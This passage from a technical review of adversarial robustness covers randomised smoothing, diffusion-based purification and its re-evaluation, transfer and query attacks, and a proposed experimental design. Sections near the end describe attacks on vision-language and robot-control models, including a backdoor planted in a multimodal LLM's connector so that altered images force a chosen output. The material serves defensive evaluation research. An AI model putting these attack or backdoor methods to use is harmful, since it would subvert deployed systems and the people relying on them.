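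The sum still includes a full-resolution component, so the optimiser could in principle produce the same noise as before, but coarse patterns now grow faster than fine ones. Suppose that a picture of 4 by 4 pixels is the sum of components with 1, 4 and 16 equal squares, and that the gradient would make every pixel equally brighter. The single square receives the summed gradient of all 16 pixels, so it moves 16 times as far as one pixel would on its own. Each square in the middle component moves 4 times as far, and each square in the finest component moves the same distance as the lone pixel, so every pixel in the picture changes by 21 times that distance. If the gradient instead alternates between brighter and darker pixels in a checkerboard, it cancels within the larger squares and only the finest component changes. The uniform change therefore grows 21 times as fast as the checkerboard.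 The tanh alters the exact numbers, but coarse patterns still grow faster.

Olah and colleagues had explained their own change of coordinates in much the same way. The best solutions stay the same, but the change affects which of them the optimiser is likely to reach.

These experiments kept CLIP's weights fixed, and CLIP is not robust. Fort and Whitaker cite earlier work in which small, easily found pixel changes fooled it. The same model can therefore produce natural-looking pictures under one search and adversarial noise under another. They suggest that a model's ability to generate images might serve as a proxy for its robustness, but their CLIP results are evidence against this, at least when the search itself favours coarse patterns. They judged the pictures mostly by eye, found that quality varied between runs and prompts, and reported that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious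 reason. They also lack a full theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns.

Attackers can exploit the same effect. Work from 2025 on vision-language models found that optimising random local crops of an image pushes the perturbation towards semantic detail, meaning recognisable elements of whatever the attacker wants the model to see. Zhao and colleagues later found that successive crops in this kind of attack produce nearly unrelated gradients, so even very noisy gradients can add up to a meaningful change.

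## Noise and denoising: measured robustness and proofs

When Sitawarin and colleagues tested groups of random transformations separately, added noise kept the most accuracy under attack. Noise also has the strongest proof of robustness. Newer defences add noise and then remove it with a generative model, which helps on ordinary images but makes the defence much harder to test.

### Randomised smoothing

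Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier f into a *smoothed* classifier g. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on them and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the image can alter g's answer if its L2 size is below

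R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies of an image x form a cloud centred on x. If the attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud keeps its shape and moves by δ, so the old and new clouds overlap. We know only that f is right on 90% of the old cloud. The worst possible f puts all its errors where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one, which means beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this classifier, the share of correct copies after the attack is

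Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a change of size 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, so the correct label still wins the vote. The share reaches 50% at a size of 0.64. Any other classifier with the same pA keeps at least as large a share, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about f and searches perfectly. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from pA and pB alone. Zhang and Liang's bound gives a radius of only 0.4 for the same noise and probabilities.

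Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise may "drown out" small perturbations, but the theorem depends only on how much the two clouds overlap, not on which features the noise destroys. The invented checkerboard from the opening section can survive the noise. It is 2 brightness levels strong in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, while noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves each pixel value by more than 100 levels. But a classifier that measures the checkerboard adds up 150,528 values, and most of the noise cancels. Measured this way, the pattern has a size of 3.04 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier therefore labels almost every noisy copy correctly if the image has the right checkerboard, and the theorem gives a radius of about 3. This certificate is valid even though the smoothed classifier relies entirely on a non-robust feature, which an attacker with a budget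 of 8/255 can reverse because that budget allows a change of L2 size 12.2.

This classifier is linear, and Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear classifier doesn't change its predictions, so smoothing only certifies robustness that the classifier already had.

### The size and cost of the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and smoothed the networks. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the image within the stated radius will alter the label.

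| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean images, so even the smallest radius lowers the score by roughly 9 points. The radii are also small for an attacker who may change every pixel. A change of size 0.64, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, moves each value by less than half a brightness level. The same change moves each value in a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, by about 3 levels.

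Gaussian noise gives a guarantee for L2 changes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the argument so that the guarantee depends on the distance between the noise distributions around the original and the changed input. Other kinds of noise therefore give other guarantees.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. Labelling an image without certifying it took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the labelling procedure abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can push an image towards a close vote. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a small chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable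 for security-critical uses.

### Denoising the noisy copies

Training f on noisy images is one way to raise pA. Another is *denoised smoothing*, which passes the noisy image through a denoiser and then an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes this as f(x + noise) = classifier(denoise(x + noise)) and credits it to Salman and colleagues (2020). The theorem allows any f, so nothing needs to be proved about the denoiser. If the denoiser raises pA from 0.9 to 0.99 in a two-class task with σ = 0.5, the radius grows from 0.64 to 1.16. The guarantee comes from the added noise, so applying the same denoiser to an image without it would give no guarantee.

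Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have worked best as denoisers for this purpose. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), they estimate the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. With a classifier trained to handle these errors, the paper reports the best certified accuracy yet for L2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing still certifies only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate images.

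### Early purifiers

*Purification* defences come without a certificate but are meant to withstand larger perturbations. They use a generative model trained on ordinary images to redraw the incoming image before classification. The hope is that adversarial images lie outside the range of natural ones and that redrawing brings them back.

PixelDefend (2018) uses a model that assigns a probability to every image. It looks for a highly probable image within a fixed distance of the input and passes that image to the classifier. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255. They dismissed attacks on the whole system because gradients vanish in the model and the attacks need a lot of computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used BPDA to get around the vanishing gradients and reduced accuracy to 9%. PixelDefend added no robustness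 when placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

Defense-GAN, also from 2018, uses a generator G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image of a handwritten digit. To classify an image x, it searches for the z whose output G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z). The designers' own attack succeeded on at most 30% of images, even with no limit on how much it could change them. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with no limit can submit a real picture of a different digit.

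The 2018 re-evaluation avoided differentiating through this search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. It minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · L(G(z))

where L is low when the classifier makes the desired mistake and c sets the balance between the two terms. This found an adversarial example for every image. The average change was 1.46 times as large as the change needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images untouched, because they already are outputs of the generator, so restricting the classifier to such images does not remove every harmful change.

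The defence as implemented does not reliably find the closest output, and its search moved many of these adversarial images to other outputs that the classifier labelled correctly. An attack with BPDA succeeded against it only 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy came from this imperfect search, and a better attack might lower it.

### How diffusion purification works

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model as the purifier:

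1. Shrink the image's contrast slightly and add Gaussian noise, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where a smaller α means more noise.
2. Run a network that estimates the noise in the image, and remove a little of it.
3. Repeat until the image should be free of noise. In the standard version, each step also adds a small amount of fresh noise.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

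The noise has to be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation but weak enough to leave the subject recognisable. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the first stage from 30 to 300 of the model's 1,000 noising steps. Clean accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, while robust accuracy peaked at about 200 steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) also found that a moderate amount of noise was best.

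Step 1 adds essentially the same noise as randomised smoothing, so we can use the theorem to estimate how much of the protection comes from that noise. With Lee and Kim's noise schedule and 100 steps, α is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale of −1 to 1, about five times as large as an 8/255 change to a single pixel value. But a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is about ten times as large as the noise along its direction. To certify robustness to it, f would have to mislabel fewer than one noisy copy in 10²⁴. Any protection at 8/255 must therefore depend on how the denoiser and classifier happen to respond.

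The usual argument for purification concerns an ideal denoiser. As Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, relate it, the probability that such a denoiser turns x into a particular image z is proportional to

p(z) · exp( −α‖z − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

where p(z) is the density of natural images at z. The output should therefore look natural and stay close to the input. Kassis and colleagues object that the real denoiser is a neural network and has weaknesses of its own. They argue that an attack with accurate gradients steers the denoiser into producing images that fool the classifier. Even an ideal denoiser might fail, since a shift in x could favour a natural image of another class.

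### Re-evaluating DiffPure

Computing the gradient through dozens or hundreds of denoising steps normally requires storing every intermediate result, which takes more memory than most graphics processors have. The DiffPure paper used the *adjoint method*, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shorter chain with fewer, longer denoising steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) obtained exact gradients by saving only the image after each step and recalculating the other intermediate results when needed.

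All the figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps, and Du and colleagues ran it for 100. Both averaged the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step.

| Evaluation | Source of gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA, identity | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
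| Lee and Kim | Shorter chain | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA, identity | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 41.76% |

About 30 points of DiffPure's reported accuracy came from attacks that missed existing adversarial examples. *ADBM* (2024), which also used full gradients, measured 45.83%. BPDA with the identity was the weakest attack, although it had defeated JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction in 2018. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that filters and JPEG leave an image nearly unchanged, as the identity assumes, whereas a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images.

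On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and 50 attack steps, Du and colleagues measured 22% accuracy for ResNet-50 behind DiffPure, whereas DiffPure's designers reported 40.93%. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, so the standard error is about 4 points. Sampling also matters on CIFAR-10. The 41.76% figure is for 510 images, but in a separate experiment on 60 images, accuracy under the same type of attack averaged 56.67%.

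Approximate gradients remain common because exact ones are so expensive. *NADD* (2026), for example, tests a new purifier with the shorter-chain method.

### Counting success against a random purifier

Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked image in 20% of purifications. A test with a single purification will count the image as robust 80% of the time. A test that runs ten purifications and counts the attack as successful if any of them leads to a wrong label will count the image as robust only 11% of the time. A majority vote over many purifications will almost always give the correct label.

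In DiffAttack's original evaluation, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved the attacked images and averaged the predictions over 50 new purifications of each, which gave an accuracy of 61.57%. They warn that stopping an attack at the first purification that fails can overstate the attack's success.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), by contrast, argue in *DiffHammer* that a test with one purification understates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues adopted their stricter count, in which an image fails if it is misclassified in any of several tests. They also corrected several errors in earlier gradient code and averaged over up to 128 purifications per step. Accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure isn't comparable with the 41.76% in the table, because the stricter count also includes errors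 caused by the defence's own randomness. An unattacked image that the classifier mislabels in 5% of purifications would fail at least one of ten tests 40% of the time.

The number of purifications also matters during the search. Wang and colleagues found that averaging gradients over all purifications can weaken an attack because some are much more vulnerable than others, so their attack targets the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues dispute the benefit because, in their tests, specialised attacks such as DiffHammer and DiffAttack did worse than standard attacks with correct gradients.

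Majority voting recovers some robustness against attacks with a norm budget. Kassis and colleagues cut accuracy under majority voting to about 0% with a different attack, which makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits their visibility with a measure of perceptual similarity. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a rival purifier, also reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under this attack. The result agrees with the earlier evidence that denoisers tend to preserve low-frequency changes. But the attack doesn't keep every pixel within 8 levels of its original value, so it doesn't show that DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 is zero.

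Exact gradients don't guarantee a successful search either. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) differentiated exactly through purifiers applied to images of web-shop pages. With two of the purifiers, accuracy was 30% and 35% at a budget of 128/255. An attacker with that budget can turn any page uniform grey, which leaves a model nothing to read, so the search probably missed harmful changes. The check covered only ten pages.

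### Removing the perturbation or relying on randomness

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images moved them farther from their clean originals in L2 distance, even though purification is named for the idea that it restores the clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly concludes that purifiers usually weaken or redirect a perturbation and rarely reverse it. Distance alone doesn't show whether harmful patterns survive, however, because a purifier could remove all of them and still redraw enough harmless texture to move the image away from the original.

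*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the role of randomness by letting the attacker know in advance which random numbers the purifier would draw. This makes the purifier a fixed function, which the study found to be much less robust. It concluded that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and do not effectively remove perturbations. *Purify++* (2023) points out that running a diffusion process without randomness forwards and then backwards restores the input exactly, including the perturbation.

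A defence that relies on randomness can still be robust, as long as no allowed change to an image fools the classifier on most random draws. Randomised smoothing works this way, and its guarantee holds even though an attacker who knew the noise could often fool the classifier on a single noisy copy. Against DiffPure at 8/255, exact-gradient attacks found a change that fooled the classifier on most draws for more than half of the images.

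Another experiment, by Du and colleagues, suggests that randomness isn't the whole explanation. They replaced the CIFAR-10 denoiser with one trained on photographs of food. Clean accuracy fell from 90.79% to 82.75%, but accuracy under attack fell further, from 35.48% to 7.65%. If both denoisers used the same amount of noise, the difference must come from what the denoisers had learned about images.

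Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a purifier that can use *guidance* to keep the redrawn image similar to the input. They tried two measures of similarity, pixel distance and SSIM, which compares local structure.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD, shorter chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel distance | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

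Guidance improves clean accuracy, but accuracy under the better attack collapses, probably because keeping the image faithful to the input also preserves more of the attacker's change. Accuracy under BPDA hardly changes, so a designer who relied on that attack would conclude that guidance had improved the defence.

Diffusion purification seems to weaken some harmful patterns by redrawing the image. It also seems to make it harder for one change to fool every redrawn version. None of these experiments shows that the weakened patterns are non-robust features. They could instead be adversarial bugs, which Crawford and colleagues found easy to disrupt.

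### Comparison with adversarial training

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training is well ahead of purification. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a list of benchmark results, gives 71.1% for the best model it takes from RobustBench, though Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already cited 73.71% from the same ranking in 2024. DiffPure's 41.76% is about 30 points lower. Lee and Kim proposed an improved purifier that uses eight rounds of purification, with less noise in the early rounds. Its accuracy under PGD was 55.82%, while an adversarially trained model with the same network architecture reached 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack.

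Purification compares better in other respects. In the tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 93.33%, compared with 87.51% for that adversarially trained model, and the classifier needed no retraining. For L2 changes of up to 0.5, its accuracy under attack was 77.65%, close to the 78.80% that Lee and Kim list for a leading adversarially trained network of the same size.

On ImageNet, at a perturbation size of 4/255, Lee and Kim's purifier reached 42.15% robust accuracy, against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested. That lead is doubtful because their attack used only 20 steps. DiffPure scored 38.71% under the same attack, but Du and colleagues later measured 22% using exact gradients, even though an undefended classifier labelled 90% of their sample correctly.

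Lee and Kim found that putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier lowered its accuracy at 8/255. The classifier scored 69.03% by itself, 58.24% when the purifier used 100 noising steps, and 52.97% when it used 200. Räber and colleagues saw a similar loss when they put an image codec in front of robust models.

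## Evidence when the attacker cannot see the transformation

Most of the attacks discussed so far follow gradients through the defended model, but the transformation may have made those gradients unreliable. Two other kinds of attack don't need them, so they can expose gradient masking. A *transfer attack* builds an adversarial image on another network, the source model, and submits it to the target. A *query attack* sends images to the target and uses its outputs to decide what to try next.

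### What a blind attack can prove

A white-box attacker can run any transfer or query attack that a less informed attacker can, so a good white-box search should do at least as well. If it does worse on the same images with the same budget, it has missed adversarial examples. Suppose a defended model keeps 70% accuracy under PGD but only 40% under a transfer attack. PGD then missed an adversarial example for at least 30% of the images, and for more if it fooled the model on some images where the transfer attack failed. The defence that applies JPEG compression 50 times had this kind of gap. Images built against a single round fooled it far more often than images built by attacking through all 50 rounds.

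A failed blind attack is much weaker evidence. The source model may rely on different patterns from the target, the attacker may run out of queries, or the transformation may discard changes that a better-informed attacker would have avoided. In the tests by Räber and colleagues, JPEG compression stopped most attacks built on the classifier alone, but almost none of the strongest attacks that accounted for the compression.

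### Random resizing inside a transfer attack

Many transfer attacks randomly resize and pad the image at each step of the search on the source model, which is usually assumed to help adversarial images transfer. The resizing and padding defence from the 2017 competition uses much the same operation, but in these attacks the target receives the finished image without it.

Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that random resizing can help or hinder an attack, depending on the source model. They attacked four ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Random resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

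They also compared six versions of ResNet-50 that differed in the budget used in adversarial training. The table gives success rates against one target, the vision transformer Swin-B.

| Training budget of the source | Without resizing | With resizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
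| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Resizing was harmful even at the smallest training budget. Against a second vision transformer, it made almost no difference at 0.5/255 and 1/255 and was clearly harmful only from 2/255 up. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100.

Jiang and Chen propose an explanation based on noise in the gradient. Averaging over random resizes removes noise but also moves the gradient away from its original direction. They measured both effects with 20 draws. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the averaged gradient had only 6% of the variance of a single gradient without resizing. For the adversarially trained one, it had 138%, because that network's gradient had little noise to begin with and the resizing added its own. The shift was about the same for both, at 93% and 92% of the original gradient's length. Averaging over resizes therefore produced a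 much cleaner gradient for the ordinary source model but had no benefit for the robust one.

They call this mechanism only a candidate. It does not easily explain the network trained at 8/255, whose gradient is as noisy as an ordinary network's. Averaging removes most of that noise, yet resizing still lowered the network's success rate by 6.6 points. The attack uses only one random resize per step, so the measurements with 20 draws do not describe it exactly.

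The target classifiers were identical with and without the resizing, so the resizing can't have removed any features from them. It changed the success rate by 10 to 15 points in either direction by altering the search. A defender who puts a similar transformation in front of a classifier also changes the gradient that a white-box attacker receives, so a change in attack success could come from the gradient alone. Zhao and colleagues' finding that gradients are nearly unrelated between random crops also suggests this.

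However, gradient geometry and features are hard to separate completely. Resizing blurs the image slightly, so it may steer the search away from fine patterns that would have fooled the target. Consistent with this, Jiang and Chen found that resizing did about half as much harm when they used a method that blurs less. They also found that, on robust source models, resizing alone lowered the success rate by 9.7 points and shifting alone by 2.3.

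Jiang and Chen warn that evaluators who leave random resizing on with a robust source model will overestimate the target's robustness. The overestimate may be smaller when the target is itself adversarially trained. In their CIFAR-10 tests, resizing lowered the attack success of one robust source model by 6.8 points against an ordinary target but did not lower it against a robust one.

### Why slightly robust source models transfer well

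The choice of source model can matter more than the resizing. Without resizing, attacks on Swin-B succeeded 41.2% of the time from the ordinary ResNet-50 and 88.4% of the time from the one trained at 0.5/255. An evaluator would have measured Swin-B's accuracy as 59% or 12%, depending on the source model.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar advantage across many architectures. They adversarially trained 36 networks and compared them with ordinary versions. Their main transfer test used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with a budget of 16/255 and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

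| Source model | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks from adversarially trained source models transfer better to both kinds of target, and the difference is largest for adversarially trained targets. Awad and colleagues also conclude that robust models are more vulnerable than ordinary ones to attacks from other robust models. That conclusion is less certain, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy and the figures include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack.

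Jiang and Chen cite one explanation, from work published in 2024, that adversarial training has two opposing effects on transfer. It helps by making the source model smoother, but strong training also hurts by making the model's gradients less similar to those of other models. On this account, a small amount of training gives the best balance.

The definition of a robust feature suggests an explanation compatible with both studies. A network trained to withstand changes of 0.5/255 cannot rely on the most fragile patterns, many of which may be specific to it. It can still use any pattern that takes a larger change to reverse, including many that an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can exploit. Ordinary target networks probably use these patterns too, since networks tend to learn the same features from the data. A network trained at 8/255 cannot use many of these patterns, so attacks on it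 must alter patterns that are harder to change. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Transformations in front of vision-language models

Several 2026 studies apply simple transformations to images before passing them to models that process both images and text. The results differ greatly depending on whether the attacker took the transformation into account.

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) used CLIP to label images from eight datasets. With 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, an attacker who ignored the defence reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%. Random noise of about the same size as the attack did not help. Noise of up to 48/255 brought accuracy on the attacked images back to 60.5%, but lowered clean accuracy to about 65.5%. To reduce this loss of accuracy on clean images, Malik and colleagues first test how far noise moves CLIP's internal features and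 apply the defence only if they move a lot. Strong noise moves the features of attacked images much further than those of clean ones. Weak noise moves them less than those of clean images, which is why earlier researchers treated unusual stability as the sign of an attack.

These images behaved like the fragile adversarial examples that Crawford and colleagues had disrupted with mild changes, although disrupting these took noise twelve times as large as the attack. The separation largely disappeared in adversarially trained versions of CLIP. The attacker built every image on the undefended model, so the 60.5% measures how many finished attacks the noise spoiled, not how many images have a harmful change that would survive the noise.

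Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of attacker on the same transformations. The attacker had already tampered with the small network that links the image encoder to the language model, so a suitably altered picture would make the model produce a chosen sentence. The perturbation budget was 32/255. Usefulness, a score for the captions of clean images, was about 0.185 without a transformation.

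| Transformation | Loss of usefulness | Success, unaware attacker | Success, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.006 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.005 | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Mild blur | 0.006 | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Strong blur | 0.014 | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.007 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.004 | 0.0% | 99.0% |

For JPEG, strong blur and 4-bit rounding alike, the informed attacker found changes within the same budget that survived the transformation on most images. An evaluator who tested only the unaware attacker would have concluded that all three were perfect defences. The informed attacker's success against 4-bit rounding is unsurprising, because the allowed values are 17 brightness levels apart and the attacker could move each pixel by 32. JPEG at quality 30 was the most effective defence against the informed attacker, but the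 attack failed with it on fewer than one image in five.

The transformations also lowered the caption score by 2% to 8%. Most of these drops are too small and irregular to rank the transformations, though the strong blur was clearly the most harmful. The attacker had created the vulnerability by tampering with the model, so the experiment measures how well image changes survive each transformation. It can't show whether an untampered model's non-robust features would survive in the same way.

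An attack can also be prepared for a transformation even if its designer does not know that the defender uses it. *VALD* (2026) compared several transformations in front of vision-language models. Clean images scored about 0.72. With random cropping, the score was 0.716 and 0.697 under two of the attacks, but only 0.359 under a third, whose search used random crops. Masking and blurring kept the score at about 0.7 under that attack. *VALD* therefore mixes transformations, so that an attack suited to one is less likely to defeat the whole defence.

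An attack designed without knowledge of the transformation can still survive it if the changes to the image are large enough. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested an attack on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The attack uses a diffusion model to alter the scene, without restricting each pixel to a small change. Under very heavy JPEG compression, it succeeded in 90% of cases on one model and 100% on the other, compared with failure rates of 23% and 14% without an attack.

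Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2025 that adversarial images often transfer poorly between vision-language models. If a transferred image fails against a defended model, the failure is therefore evidence that the transformation helped only if the same image succeeds against that model without the transformation.

### Images protected before publication

Tools that protect artists from imitation reverse the usual order of moves. Before publishing a picture, the artist adds a faint, optimised perturbation intended to make image generators imitate its style badly. Anyone who downloads the picture can then compress, blur or redraw it, and the artist can no longer adjust the perturbation. These tools therefore depend on whether a transformation spoils a finished perturbation, which is the easier of the two questions about transformations.

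The artist can prepare for particular transformations by including them in the optimisation, but must do so in advance and keep the changes small enough to leave the picture attractive. The copier can try several transformations, keep whichever works best and return later with a better one. Removing an artist's protection is therefore weak evidence that the same transformation would work as a defence, because an attacker who targets a classifier usually acts after the transformation is chosen and can design a new change to suit it.

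### The cost of an unknown transformation

The clearest measurements of how much a hidden transformation protects a model come from *decision-based* attacks, in which the attacker queries the model and sees only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the boundary attack, described such attacks as less affected by simple defences than attacks that use gradients or scores. An attacker who ignores the transformation can still waste most of their effort.

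Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, attacked an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 with several transformations in front of it. The table shows the average L2 size of the adversarial changes that one attack found. Without a transformation, the average was 3.6.

| Transformation | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
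|---|---|---|
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| A learned codec | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The result for shrinking follows from how many pixels the method used here keeps, which is about one in 21. If the attacker spreads a change evenly over the large image, only 1/21 of its squared length reaches the classifier. The change must therefore be √21, or about 4.6, times as large to have the same effect, and 3.6 × 4.6 is about 16.5. The unaware attacker did worse only because it changed pixels that the classifier never received. Shrinking removed none of the patterns that the classifier used, because the classifier had always worked on images of 224 by 224 pixels.

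The informed attacker needed smaller changes to succeed against JPEG and 4-bit rounding than against the classifier alone. Both transformations round values, which can enlarge a change that just crosses a rounding threshold. Compression may also have moved some images closer to a class boundary.

Only the learned codec still forced the informed attacker to make much larger changes. This may be partly because the attack again failed to find smaller changes that would work. It passed its estimated gradient back through the codec, and Räber and colleagues found that the gradient of a codec of the same type is no more useful than random numbers.

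Attackers who didn't know the transformation needed larger changes than those who did, even with more queries, and the size of the changes stopped falling after about 10,000 queries. Identifying the transformation took far fewer. Sitawarin and colleagues guessed a transformation and checked whether the system's labels were consistent with the guess. On publicly hosted models, this took an average of 52 queries for a crop, 70 for a JPEG setting and 632 for an arbitrary resize. A resize from a short list of common ones took about 49. The attacker only has to identify the transformation once and can then attack any number of images.

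*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) put the price of commercial image classifiers at $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so identifying even an arbitrary resize would cost less than a dollar. But a service may restrict or suspend an account that submits too many images it classifies as harmful, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023). They found that existing decision-based attacks submit many such images, and designed versions that submit 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer. A transformation that makes the search longer is therefore more useful to a defender who also monitors accounts.

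Attackers can also exploit the transformation itself. An image-scaling attack, for example, hides a picture in a large image so that it appears when the system shrinks the image. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) exploited this weakness in a query attack on the classifier and found that most existing protections for the scaling step were ineffective.

Random transformations are harder for the attacker to handle because the same image can produce different outputs. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) studies a defence that adds random noise to every query. Sitawarin and colleagues report that even a small amount of noise impeded all the decision-based attacks that existed at the time. Their method of identifying a transformation would probably suffer too, since it depends on labels changing only when the attacker changes the image.

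Noise can obstruct a query attack without making the classifier more robust. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) distinguishes defences that transform the image from defences that alter only the scores reported to the user. The second kind keeps every predicted label the same, so every adversarial image that existed before still works, and a query attack can fail only because its search did not find one. Transforming the image can misdirect the attacker's search in the same way, but it can also change the prediction for an ordinary user's image.

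An attacker can often average out the noise by repeating queries. Suppose the attacker compares two nearly identical images whose true scores differ by 0.01, and noise gives each reported score a random error of 0.05. The error in the difference is then about 0.07, and averaging 50 repetitions reduces it to 0.01. Each comparison then takes 100 queries instead of two. An attack that needed 900 queries without noise would need 45,000, costing $45 to $68 at the 2023 prices.

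## An experiment to separate feature removal from failed search

JPEG compression discards image detail and blocks the gradient, so when an attack on a JPEG-protected classifier fails, either effect could be the reason. An experiment could separate these effects by including transformations that only remove information and others that only obstruct the search. The design below combines published methods, but nobody appears to have reported it as a single experiment.

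### Four arms and a control

The design crosses two factors, which gives four arms.

| | Search not obstructed | Search obstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Information kept | No transformation | Unchanged image, gradient withheld |
| Information removed | Smooth blur, exact gradient | Rounding or JPEG |

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so an attacker can differentiate it exactly. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that designers of random defences use only differentiable transformations, because this makes evaluation more reliable. The blur arm meets this recommendation, but the JPEG arm deliberately uses a non-differentiable transformation.

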